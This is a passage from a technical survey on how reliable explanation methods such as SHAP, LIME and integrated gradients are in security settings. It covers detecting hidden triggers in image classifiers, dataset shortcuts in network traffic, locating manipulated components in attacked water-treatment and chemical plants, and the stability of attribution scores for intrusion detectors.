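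In all of these tests, the tool was given inputs that contained the trigger. An engineer who checks a new model usually does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They altered medical scans and dog photographs so that a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background indicated the correct label, and trained models that relied on these cues. They tested four gradient-based attribution methods, including integrated gradients, but not LIME or SHAP.

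The methods generally highlighted the tag or the stripes when a picture contained them, but they had trouble with the blur, which is harder to see as a distinct feature. They also highlighted the tag even for models that did not rely on it. Their biggest limitation is that no map can highlight the tag if an engineer looks only at pictures without it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers relied on a planted cue. The median answer for these faulty models was 4 when participants saw no explanation. With attribution maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about such cues. The maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the models. The only group that rejected them had been warned and used a different type of tool, which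 measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a different way to measure whether explanations can reveal unknown cues and concludes, more optimistically, that some may be effective. The domain-name study partly supports this, since Drichel and Meyer did not start with a list of suspected cues. But unlike the 200 participants, they looked at groups of explanations from more than a million names, could read the features as text, and could run an experiment whenever something looked odd.

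Since then, research on planted triggers in images has made more progress with tools that generate images or written descriptions of whatever produces a given output, without needing a picture of the trigger. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) challenged entrants to identify four secret triggers, such as a carrot that made the classifier output "drum". Two of the five entries identified all four. Triggers that change the style of an entire image remained very difficult to find.

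### Artifacts in 2026

Security datasets still contain artifacts of the kind Warnecke and colleagues described, as recent research on encrypted internet traffic shows. A classifier can't read the contents of encrypted packets, so it has to rely on timing, sizes and addressing information, which often reflect how the data was recorded. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) points to timestamps that identify a mobile app in one dataset but not elsewhere, and to internet addresses that stop being useful once a network reassigns them. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) examines a popular dataset for recognising virtual private network traffic and warns that identifiers specific to each application may reveal the correct label.

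Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *ShortcutCatcher*, try to find such shortcuts without an expert. They note that explanations show what a model relies on, but not whether relying on it is harmful. To check for harm, their program removes each of the features with the highest importance scores in turn, retrains the model without it, and tests the new version on a second dataset recorded under different conditions. If the model does better on that dataset without a feature, the program treats the feature as a shortcut. It then discards the most harmful shortcut and repeats the process.

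The program found artifacts left by the recording equipment in widely used datasets, including timestamps and incorrect checksums (numbers that computers use to detect transmission errors). Removing these shortcuts made some models up to three times as accurate on data from new conditions.

This automates much of the work that Beltiukov and colleagues did by hand and can be repeated for many models, but it depends on the choice of the second dataset. If the same faulty equipment recorded both datasets, an incorrect checksum could predict the label equally well in each, and the program would not remove it. Choosing a suitable second dataset still requires someone who knows how both were recorded.

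## Industrial plants: finding the manipulated sensor

When LIME and integrated gradients disagreed about a code snippet in the malware studies, there was no record of which instruction had mattered to the network. Research on industrial plants partly solves this problem. Engineers have deliberately attacked test plants and recorded which component they manipulated and when, so anyone can check whether a method ranks that component first. This check tests whether the method finds the cause of the event. The model may have used something else, so a score can describe the model correctly and still lead an operator to the wrong component.

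An *industrial control system* runs a physical process such as water treatment. Its *sensors* measure the process, and its *actuators*, such as pumps and valves, change it. An attacker who gets into the system can falsify a reading or a command. If a false reading shows a full tank as empty, the controller may keep filling it until it overflows. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) tested whether eight attribution methods could identify the falsified signal.

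### How the detector raises an alarm

Recorded attacks on plants are rare, so most detectors learn from normal operation alone. At each moment the model takes the last h readings of every signal and predicts the next ones:

(xₜ₋ₕ, …, xₜ₋₁) → x̂ₜ

Here xₜ is the list of all sensor and actuator values at time t, and x̂ₜ is the model's prediction of that list. The neural networks in the study used the last 50 readings. The detector then compares the prediction with the values that the plant reports. For signal j, the error is:

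sⱼ = (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

The detector raises an alarm if the average error over all signals exceeds a threshold. For the neural networks, this threshold was the 99.95th percentile of the errors on normal validation data.

The alarm applies to the plant as a whole. The simplest way to look for the manipulated signal is *raw error ranking*, which lists the signals in order of sⱼ. This can go wrong, as in a made-up plant with three signals: the water level in a tank, the flow into the tank and the speed of a pump. One unit is one standard deviation of normal operation. An attacker raises the level reading to one unit above its prediction. The average squared error is 0.33, so a detector with a threshold of 2 raises no alarm. The controller then reacts to the false level by closing the inlet valve, and the flow drops to three units below its prediction. The squared errors are now 1, 9 and 0, their average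 is 3.33, and the alarm goes off. Raw error ranking puts the flow first, although the attacker changed only the level reading.

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA explain a model with one output, whereas this model has an output for every signal. Fung and colleagues followed earlier research and explained only the prediction for the signal with the highest error. In the example, SHAP would score the recent readings by their influence on the predicted flow. The level could still get the highest score if the model relied on it to predict the flow. But if the model mostly used earlier flow values, SHAP would give the level a low score, which would accurately describe the model. Saliency maps don't require choosing one prediction to explain because they can score each signal's effect on the total error.

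### A test with 156 known answers

The study used two water systems in Singapore, SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) and WADI (Water Distribution), and a simulated chemical plant called the Tennessee Eastman process (TEP).

| Plant | Sensor manipulations | Actuator manipulations | Total | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 24 | 19 | 43 | 0.06–36.31 |
| WADI | 16 | 8 | 24 | 0.5–91 |
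| TEP | 56 | 33 | 89 | 2–5 |

The water systems' operators carried out 47 attacks on their own systems. Some attacks involved several components, and the researchers counted each manipulation separately. For the chemical plant, the researchers produced the data themselves by manipulating one signal at a time, by four different amounts. Of 100 attempts, 11 shut the simulation down and left no usable data.

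Two of the five detectors, AR and PASAD, are statistical methods that model each signal separately. The other three are neural networks that learn how the signals change together. One is a convolutional network (CNN), and the other two have an internal memory (GRU and LSTM). The eight attribution methods were LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, saliency maps, integrated gradients, two more gradient-based methods, and a counterfactual method that swaps one signal at a time between its observed and normal value.

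To compare them, Fung and colleagues introduced a measure called *AvgRank*. For each manipulation, they sorted the signals by score, found the position of the manipulated one and divided it by the number of signals in the plant. AvgRank is the average of these fractions:

AvgRank = (1/N) Σ (rᵢ / Mᵢ), for i = 1 to N

N is the number of manipulations, rᵢ is the rank of the manipulated signal and Mᵢ is the number of signals. If the manipulated signal comes 10th out of 50, the result is 0.2, so an operator working down the list has to consider 20% of the signals to reach it. Lower is better, and a random order would give about 0.5.

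An average can hide a lot of variation. A method that ranks one manipulated signal 1st out of 50 and another 19th also averages 0.2, so the researchers also reported how often raw error ranking put the manipulated signal in the top one, five or ten.

### Accuracy at the moment of the alarm

Earlier results had looked promising. Kravchik and Shabtai had traced eight out of ten SWaT attacks to the right place by looking at a few signals with high errors, but the dataset contains 32 attacks. On the full set of manipulations, raw error ranking did much worse:

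| Detector | Manipulations detected | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

Even with the detector that did best on the top-ten measure, the manipulated signal was missing from the top ten 28% of the time. The two statistical detectors caught the most manipulations but were the worst at locating them, probably because they model each signal separately and so can't tell a false reading from a component's normal reaction to it. The rows are not strictly comparable because each detector caught a different set of manipulations.

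One might expect SHAP to improve on a plain list of errors. At the moment of the alarm, it made the ranking worse with all three neural networks, as did the other two methods that reached this stage:

| Method (AvgRank) | CNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.187 | 0.141 | 0.171 |
| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.193 | 0.214 |
| Saliency maps | 0.257 | 0.221 | 0.248 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.242 | 0.236 |

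In a plant with 50 signals, SHAP would place the culprit around 10th or 11th on average, and raw error between 7th and 9th.

LIME is missing from the table because Fung and colleagues excluded it after a preliminary test. They took a window of normal data and treated the model's own prediction as the correct answer, so that the error was zero. They then changed one signal by two standard deviations, which made it the only possible source of error, and checked where each method ranked it. SHAP, LEMNA and saliency maps did best, and only these three were tested on the real attacks. Fung and colleagues attribute LIME's poor result to its linear approximation. That probably does not fully explain it, because KernelSHAP also fits a linear formula.

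The preliminary test also helps explain SHAP's later failure. With the CNN on SWaT data, SHAP gave the altered signal an average rank of 2.6, compared with 16.4 for raw error. SHAP could find a change to the model's input when nothing else in the plant responded to it, but in a real attack the controller and the water respond within seconds.

### Too early or too late

One SWaT attack shows the problem with timing. The attacker raised the reading of AIT504, a chemical sensor, to 16, which shut down a reverse-osmosis sequence. The prediction error for AIT504 was too small to trigger the GRU detector, so the alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after the shutdown had pushed many other signals away from their predicted values.

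A window of 50 readings that ends when this attack starts contains only normal data, so it provides almost no evidence about AIT504. A window that ends at the alarm starts after the jump in the reading and contains many side effects. The most informative window starts when the attack does, because it contains the manipulation and the plant's first reactions but few of the later ones.

The researchers grouped the detected manipulations by how long after the start the alarm came. For the CNN, AvgRank at the alarm was:

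| Time of alarm | Manipulations | Raw error | SHAP | Saliency maps | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (0–49 seconds) | 52 | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.304 | 0.388 |
| Slightly late (50–99 seconds) | 10 | 0.228 | 0.113 | 0.145 | 0.122 |
| Very late (100 seconds or more) | 41 | 0.095 | 0.182 | 0.225 | 0.096 |

SHAP did best in the middle group, but that group is small. The three groups also contain different attacks, and the manipulations that set off an alarm at once may differ in other ways from those that took minutes to trigger one.

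A second comparison avoids this problem by keeping the attacks the same and moving the window so that it starts when the manipulation does. SHAP's AvgRank improved from 0.224 to 0.167 for the CNN, from 0.193 to 0.139 for the GRU and from 0.214 to 0.171 for the LSTM. Even so, it was only about the same as raw error, which scored 0.164, 0.146 and 0.177 on the same windows. LEMNA, which performed poorly on malware, improved far more, to 0.112, 0.083 and 0.107.

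Because nobody knows during an attack when it started, Fung and colleagues recommend using attribution after the event as well as in real time. Many plants store past readings in a database called a data historian, which an engineer can use to try several time windows and see which signals stay near the top of the ranking. This could also help with attacks that set off no alarm. For manipulations that the detectors missed, raw error was little better than chance, with an AvgRank between 0.334 and 0.379, while SHAP stayed between 0.172 and 0.195. The engineer would still need another reason to examine that period, such as a damaged pump.

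### Small changes and on/off actuators

The type of manipulation mattered as much as the timing. With the window in its ideal position, all the methods found large manipulations more easily than small ones. For SHAP, the correlation between AvgRank and the logarithm of the manipulation's size ranged from −0.50 to −0.60, depending on the detector. This limits the practical value of the scores, because a reading 30 standard deviations from normal is usually obvious without them.

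The kind of component also made a large difference. These are the AvgRank figures for the CNN:

| Manipulated component | Raw error | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.162 | 0.176 | 0.085 |
| Actuator with a continuous range | 0.306 | 0.059 | 0.034 |
| On/off actuator | 0.330 | 0.275 | 0.291 |

SHAP was excellent at finding a manipulated actuator with a continuous range, such as a valve that can open to any degree, but poor at finding one that is either on or off. Fung and colleagues suggest that this is because the methods treat an on/off value as a continuous number, as if a pump could be 40% on. Another possible reason is that neither state is unusual in itself, only in combination with other readings. For example, an open inlet valve is normal when the tank is low but dangerous when the tank is full.

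Attackers can make manipulations even harder to locate by changing several components at once, which raised SHAP's AvgRank for the CNN from 0.151 to 0.231. They can also change a value gradually. In the chemical plant, replacing a constant false value with a slow drift to the same value raised the average time to detection with the CNN from 200 to 1,232 seconds, and SHAP's AvgRank from 0.223 to 0.362. Only five manipulations were suitable for this comparison, because all three detectors had to catch every version.

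### Combining the methods

Raw error worked best for sensors and early alarms, while the attribution methods worked best for continuous actuators and well-placed windows. The researchers therefore combined them in an *ensemble*, which adds up the normalised scores from raw error (E), saliency maps (G) and LEMNA (L):

sensor score = E + G + L

actuator score = E + βG + βL

The weight β gives the attribution methods more influence when the signal is an actuator. Suppose a valve has scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and a level sensor has 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. With β = 1, the sensor ranks first, with a total of 1.1 against the valve's 0.8. With β = 2.5, the valve's total rises to 0.1 + 2.5 × (0.3 + 0.4) = 1.85, and it ranks first.

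The ensemble beat each of its three components at most points in time, including after a real alarm. It worked best with a β of about 2.5 and a delay of 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. Fung and colleagues chose these settings on the same attacks they used to measure the results, so the advantage could be smaller in another plant. They left SHAP out of the ensemble. An engineer using SHAP in a plant like these should probably treat it as one source of evidence among several and also check the raw errors.

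### What operators would do with the list

Whether an imperfect list is worth having depends on who has to search it. The researchers asked seven people who work with control systems to rate hypothetical lists from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The lists differed in length and in how often they omitted the manipulated component:

| Signals shown | Often omitted | Sometimes omitted | Rarely omitted |
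|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

The percentages are the omission rates. Participants rated a list of all 34 signals 2.43. The middle column roughly matches the ensemble's performance on SWaT with the LSTM, and the "often omitted" column roughly matches raw error's performance. At the ensemble's level of accuracy, participants found the list moderately useful only if it showed 20 signals. The survey was small and used hypothetical outputs, but it suggests that a tool that names only one suspect signal would suit operators badly.

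Participants said they would use the scores to choose follow-up tests and to see how components are related. Some complained of false alarms that led to "wild goose chases". *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025), a later study with 18 interviews, found that practitioners often struggle with diagnosing alarms and other tasks beyond detection. Practitioners therefore do need help with diagnosis, though current attribution scores provide it only partly.

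### From a ranking to a diagnosis

An attack on the SWaT valve MV101 shows why an expert must interpret the scores. In SWaT's naming scheme, the letters stand for the type of component and the first digit for the stage of the plant, so MV101 is a motorised valve in stage 1, where raw water enters a tank. *ShaTS* (2025) compares ordinary SHAP with a version that assigns Shapley values to groups of readings, such as all those from one component or one stage. Neither method ranked the valve in its top three. SHAP ranked the flow meter FIT101 first and the level sensor LIT101 second, and ShaTS reversed the two.

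Both methods failed by the AvgRank standard. An engineer who knows the stage could still use either list to narrow the search considerably, because the valve controls the flow that FIT101 measures, and the flow changes the level that LIT101 measures. If both readings are disturbed, the valve is an obvious possible cause, but an attacker may also have falsified the level reading and caused the controller to move the valve.

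Simple physics can help to separate these possibilities. The level in a tank with straight sides changes at this rate:

change in level per hour = (flow in − flow out) / area of the tank's base

Suppose 2.5 cubic metres flow into the tank per hour, 2 flow out, and the tank's base measures one square metre. The level should then rise by half a metre per hour. If LIT101 shows a steady level, its reading is probably false or the tank is leaking. If it shows the expected rise although the control program calls for a closed valve, the engineer should examine the valve and the commands it received. This reasoning relies on the piping layout, the control program and the tank's dimensions, none of which appear in the importance scores.

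Some of this knowledge can go into the method. Grouping the readings by stage is a simple way to include the plant's layout. In an attack on MV504, a valve in stage 5, ShaTS used this grouping and correctly ranked stage 5 first, with 31.6% of the total importance. Ordinary SHAP ranked stage 1 first, with 39.4%, which would have sent the operator to the wrong end of the plant.

*System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) goes further by using a language model to infer rules for how components normally behave together. In one example, the level at LIT101 was rising and unstable. This was consistent with the rule for pump P102 but not with the rules for valve MV101 and pump P101, so those two were the most plausible contributors. This resembles the engineer's reasoning and narrows the search to two components that someone can inspect.

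### Scores for pairs of components

A list of single components is an awkward way to describe an anomaly that consists of an open valve and a full tank. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, therefore score pairs as well. Their method works like LIME, except that the formula it fits, called a *factorization machine*, has an extra term for each pair of signals:

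ŷ = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩xᵢxⱼ, where the second sum runs over all pairs

Here ŷ is the estimated output, b is a constant and wᵢ is the score for signal i alone. Each signal also has a short list of numbers, vᵢ, and the score for a pair is the dot product of the two lists, ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩. A plant with 50 signals has 1,225 pairs, but with ten numbers per signal the method learns only 500 numbers to score them all.

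SHAP splits a joint effect between the features involved, as in the login example, so its scores don't show that the effect was joint. A factorization machine shows the interaction separately. When attackers manipulated the chemical sensors AIT402 and AIT502 together, this method gave each sensor a high individual score and showed a strong interaction between them.

For comparison with other methods, Avdalović and colleagues merged the individual and pair scores into one ranking. On SWaT, with an LSTM detector, an equal mix of the two gave these results:

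| Method | AvgRank, all attacks | Top 1, all attacks | AvgRank, multi-component attacks | Top 1, multi-component attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization machine | 0.341 | 6.8% | 0.154 | 25% |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 6.3% | 0.189 | 10% |
| LEMNA | 0.302 | 6.2% | 0.201 | 10% |
| LIME | 0.359 | 0% | 0.171 | 0% |

The pair terms helped with attacks on several components, as intended, but the detector caught only eight such attacks. SHAP had the better AvgRank over all attacks. LIME never ranked the right component first, which supports the decision to drop it from the earlier study. SHAP's top-1 accuracy was 71% for attacks on single components in WADI but 6% for all attacks on SWaT, so an engineer can't assume that accuracy in one plant will carry over to another.

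A pair score also has no direction. It can show that a valve and a level sensor matter jointly, but not whether the valve disturbed the level or a false level moved the valve. *From Graphs to Gradients* (Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues, 2026) tests a method on SWaT that has the same limitation. The method assigns a higher "energy" to abnormal combinations of readings than to normal ones, then measures how much each component contributes to the rise. The paper reports almost perfect identification of root causes, but it compares the method with GNNExplainer, a tool for graph-based neural networks, not with LIME or SHAP. The researchers deliberately left out the direction of cause because it is often impossible to recover from data in a plant full of feedback loops, though an engineer can read much of it from the control program.

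Graph-based detectors that learn the links between components have a similar weakness. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, use such links to trace possible causes, but they cite earlier research warning that the links a model learns from data may not match the physical ones.

There has been less progress on the most difficult attacks. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports results for each of 24 SWaT attacks. The method easily identified the manipulated sensor in the attack on AIT504. For ten of the 24 attacks, including the first in the dataset, none of the manipulated components appeared in its top three.

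### Adding the plant's documents

Some of the knowledge an engineer uses to turn scores into a diagnosis can be written down and given to a language model. Dutta (2025), in *AXIS*, combined the ensemble's scores with a searchable collection of 230 documents covering component specifications, connections from the piping diagrams, descriptions of each stage and 83 known techniques for attacking control systems. A language model received the top-ranked component, statistics on its behaviour and the relevant documents, then wrote a summary with possible causes, consequences and remedies.

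Six people with little or no experience of control systems rated their confidence in understanding the problem at 4.5 out of 5 with these summaries, and at 3.0 with only the scores and a piping diagram. The summaries were less accurate about physical consequences, averaging 1.25 out of 2. Dutta ran the main test on eight attacks for which the ensemble had already found the right component, so the results show how well the system explains a correct ranking.

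In a further test, the attackers had manipulated AIT402 and AIT502 to cause a chemical overdose, but the ensemble ranked AIT201, a conductivity sensor, first. Given only this top-ranked component, the language model wrote a confident account of a minor conductivity disturbance and missed the attack. The plant documents made the account more convincing but no more accurate. When the model received the top three components, which included both manipulated sensors, it identified the large changes in those two as the main problem and dismissed the conductivity reading.

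*Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement. A simulation of the plant checks the readings against numbered rules about how the plant's components should behave. A language model interprets the violations only after the simulation has flagged them. It can't change the detection result, and it must cite the number of each rule it relies on. An operator who doubts the explanation can look up the rule and compare it with the readings.

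## Intrusion detectors: how stable the scores are

In the plant experiments, researchers could compare a ranking with the component that the attackers had manipulated. They can rarely do this for network intrusion detectors, because a record of an attack doesn't show which features a detector relied on. An engineer can still check *stability*, which is how little an explanation changes when the engineer reruns the method or changes something irrelevant.

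Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised the concern in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018). They argued that similar inputs should have similar explanations, and found that common methods often fell short. Their measure looks for the worst case near an input x:

Lip(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here φ(x) is the list of importance scores for x, x′ is a slightly altered version of x, and the bars denote the size of a difference. A high value means a small change to the input can cause a large change in the scores.

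A change in the scores is not always a fault. If the model works differently at x′, an accurate explanation has to differ too. It therefore matters what changed between two explanations:

| What changed | What a difference in the scores means |
|---|---|
| Random seed, the number that determines which samples the software draws | Error, because the model and the question are the same |
| Number of samples | Error, which shrinks as the number grows |
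| Reference data | Error if the rows are a random sample from the intended comparison group; a correct answer to another question if they come from a different group |
| Feature encoding, such as age bands in place of exact ages | Largely a true report, because the model receives different values |
| Small change to the input | True report if the method is exact; partly error if it relies on sampling |
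| Retraining | True report of a different model, plus any sampling error |

### When two scores are close

Suppose an explanation gives failed logins an average score of 0.21 and connection length an average of 0.19. Each score has a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs, and the errors are normal and independent. The gap between the scores then averages 0.02, with this standard deviation:

√(0.03² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.042

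The order reverses when the gap falls below zero. Zero is 0.47 standard deviations below the average gap, so this happens in about 32% of runs. A third feature with an average score of 0.05 and the same noise would overtake connection length in about one run in 2,000. The noise therefore makes the order of the top two unreliable but rarely promotes a minor feature.

It is slightly optimistic to assume that the errors in SHAP scores are independent. The scores must add up to a fixed total, so an overestimate for one feature means underestimates for others. If the errors in the top two scores exactly offset each other, the two features switch order in about 37% of runs.

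If the noise comes from random sampling, there is one correct order for the model, and about a third of runs produce a wrong one. If it comes from retraining, every run may produce the correct order for its own model.

### A detector for connected devices

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) measured how stable explanations were for a detector that protects internet-connected devices, and how much computing resources they required. The data came from CICIoT2023, a collection of 46.8 million traffic records from a network of 105 devices, covering 33 kinds of attack. About 55% of the records were exact duplicates, so a random split could have put the same record in both the training and test data. Tolay removed the duplicates and any records with conflicting labels, which left 20.6 million records with 39 features each.

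Tolay then trained three tree-based detectors on the same five million records: a single decision tree, a random forest of 150 trees, and an XGBoost model of 300 trees, built in sequence so that each corrected the errors of the earlier ones. Tolay computed the importance scores with TreeSHAP.

To test stability, Tolay took 100 records, half of them attacks, and slightly altered nine continuous measurements, such as packet rate and average packet size. The standard deviation of each alteration was 1% of the measurement's interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its values. Tolay kept an altered copy only if the detector's classification stayed the same and its confidence changed by no more than 0.05.

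| | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score, equal numbers of attacks and benign records | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.984 |
| False alarms among benign records | 0.97% | 0.23% | 0.46% |
| Time to explain 5,000 records | 5.6 s | 700.8 s | 1.5 s |
| Overlap of the top five features | 0.866 | 0.885 | 0.783 |
| Rank correlation over all features | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| Relative change in the scores (lower is better) | 0.162 | 0.097 | 0.189 |

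The overlap is a *Jaccard similarity*, the number of features that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. Two top-five lists that share four features contain six different features in total, so their overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. This was the median for XGBoost, so in a typical comparison a tiny change in the traffic replaced one of the five top-ranked features. The rank correlation of 0.961 does not show this because it covers all 39 features.

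TreeSHAP doesn't draw random samples, and when Tolay repeated the test, every stability figure was identical. The differences in scores between similar inputs therefore reflect how the model treats those inputs. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so a slightly larger packet can send a record down another branch and shift importance from some features to others, even if the model's final confidence barely changes.

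The scores shifted more for attacks than for benign traffic. The relative change was 0.279 for attacks and 0.046 for benign records with the decision tree, and 0.242 and 0.135 with XGBoost. This is a drawback because analysts mostly read explanations of suspected attacks. The top-five overlap was lower for attacks with the random forest but almost equal for the two classes with the decision tree, so it did not show the same pattern.

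The random forest had the most stable explanations, but they took about 476 times as long to compute as XGBoost's. Its trees could be up to 20 levels deep, compared with eight for XGBoost, and TreeSHAP is much slower on deep trees. Tolay projects that explaining the full test set of 3.1 million records would take about 120 hours for the random forest and 15 minutes for XGBoost.

Explaining only some verdicts saves time. Explaining only the alerts cut the work by about half on the balanced test, but left every missed attack unexplained, because the detector had labelled those records benign. Tolay prefers to also explain a benign verdict if the estimated probability of an attack exceeds a low threshold (0.65% for XGBoost). This rule covered 95% of missed attacks and saved 23% of the work, but it saved only 2.6% on the original test set, where 95% of the records were attacks.

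These figures imply that the rule skips about 47% of benign records, so the saving could approach 47% on a network with very few attacks. Tolay measured utility only as workload and coverage, and did not test whether the explanations helped analysts.

### Age bands and the seed-noise floor

Engineers often replace exact values with bands, such as short, medium and long connections. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured how this affects KernelSHAP and LIME. The study used census data instead of network traffic, with a random forest that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

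Patel trained the model on exact ages and then froze it. Before each age reached the model, a conversion step replaced it with the midpoint of a band. Patel used three, five or ten bands, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people. With three bands of equal width, every age under about 41 was replaced with 29.2. Patel explained predictions for the same 120 people in every condition and repeated each run with different seeds, which produced 3,240 SHAP and 5,400 LIME explanations.

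The study's main strength is that it measures a *seed-noise floor*, the amount by which the age score changes when only the seed changes. The median change was 0.09% of the total size of all the scores for KernelSHAP and 0.44% for LIME, so LIME was about five times as noisy at these settings.

In the six main conditions, the age bands changed KernelSHAP's age score by 2.4 to 59 times its noise floor. LIME's age score changed by clearly more than its floor in only two conditions, both with three bands. In the other four, someone who compared single LIME runs could not have separated the effect of the bands from noise. The bands may still have had an effect there, because Patel compared exact and banded ages using the same seed, whereas the floor comes from comparing different seeds.

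The changed SHAP scores correctly describe a changed input. Patel proves that KernelSHAP gives the same result as explaining the original model for a person with the banded age, against reference people whose ages are also banded.

Checking only the predictions would have missed most of these changes. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94% had a large change in their SHAP age score with no change in class. The feature order was much more stable, and the median overlap of the top three features was perfect in every condition. The bands would therefore matter to someone who quotes the size of the age score, but hardly at all if only the main reasons are needed.

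By default, LIME's software divides each continuous feature into four bands before it fits the linear formula, so users may be working with bands without knowing it. Patel turned this setting off for the main comparison because otherwise LIME would have used age bands in every condition.

### New reference rows and new models

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measures how reference data affects the scores by keeping a model fixed and drawing a new set of 100 background rows for each run. In one example, where a credit model rejected an applicant with high confidence, two runs gave entirely different top three features: credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the second. Some of this variation may come from KernelSHAP's sampling of feature combinations, which the seed did not fully control.

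A common remedy is to condense the reference data into a few cluster centres using K-means. This made the scores more similar between runs, but they could differ sharply from scores based on the full training data.

Retraining can also change the order of the features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared the SHAP rankings of 50 models on the same test set, after training them on the same data with different seeds. The order was unstable for 23% of feature pairs, and for 37% when the train-test split also varied.

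*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that SHAP rankings from intrusion detectors trained on different portions of the data had correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 across three datasets. Within a small group of related features that measure how irregular the traffic is, the correlations were only 0.57 to 0.66, because features with overlapping information swapped ranks.

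The scores can all be accurate despite these reversals. If two features carry nearly the same information, one model may rely on the first and another on the second. An engineer investigating an alert should explain the model that raised it. A researcher drawing conclusions about attacks in general should look for features that stay important across many models.

### Why robustness scores rank LIME and SHAP differently

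Two recent studies appear to contradict each other. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, found LIME more robust than SHAP on all five datasets. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, found SHAP more robust in all 12 comparisons.

Vascotto and colleagues moved each input slightly toward other typical cases, kept the altered copies whose prediction did not change, and averaged the rank correlation between the original explanation and the new ones. On a scale where 100 means identical rankings, LIME scored between 18 and 56 and SHAP between 9 and 36. DeepLIFT, a method that uses a neural network's internal workings, scored between 79 and 98.

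Văduva and colleagues added random noise of about 3% to the numerical features and measured how much the sizes of the scores changed:

CIES = 1 − (weighted change in the scores) / (weighted size of the original scores)

The Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES) has a minimum of zero. It weights features in proportion to 1/rank, so the top feature counts twice as much as the second and three times as much as the third. For a random forest that predicted which telephone customers would leave, SHAP scored 0.954 and LIME 0.829. The gap was widest for a model of staff departures, where SHAP scored 0.936 and LIME 0.524.

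Two made-up explanations show how far the measures can diverge:

| Scores before | Scores after | Rank correlation | CIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

In the first row, two negligible features swap places, which halves the rank correlation but barely affects CIES. In the second, every score falls by half, which greatly reduces CIES but does not change the rank correlation.

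The studies also used different models. Văduva and colleagues explained ensembles of decision trees with exact SHAP values, while Vascotto and colleagues applied general-purpose versions of both methods to neural networks. So neither result shows which method is more stable in general. Engineers who need a reliable shortlist should measure the overlap of the top features, and those who report the sizes of the scores should measure how much the scores vary.

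Even CIES, the best-designed measure, partly reflects the model's own stability as well as that of the explanation method. For random forests, about half the variation in CIES between inputs was shared with the stability of the predictions. A high score can therefore mean only that the model responds smoothly to small changes in the input.

### Tiny weights that did not mean "unimportant"

A stability figure does not show how to interpret a low score. For example, in a tutorial in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) trained a detector to recognise computers under an attacker's remote control. The detector used 12 features from the CTU-13 dataset of network flows, which are summaries of the traffic between two machines. They then explained its classifications of 140 flows. LIME gave very low weights to all the features for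 almost every flow.

Nadeem and colleagues interpret the low weights as a sign that LIME had little confidence about the prediction in that neighbourhood. They warn against concluding instead that none of the features mattered much and that similar flows would get the same verdict.

A feature with a weight near zero can also have a strong effect on the verdict. Suppose a detector flags connections that are either very short or very long. For a connection of medium length, the alert score rises whether LIME shortens or lengthens it. The best straight line through these results is flat, so duration gets a weight near zero.

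The analyst should therefore check how well LIME's formula fits before interpreting the weights. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the formula reproduces. It was typically about 0.55 in Patel's study, so the formula did not reproduce nearly half of the variation.

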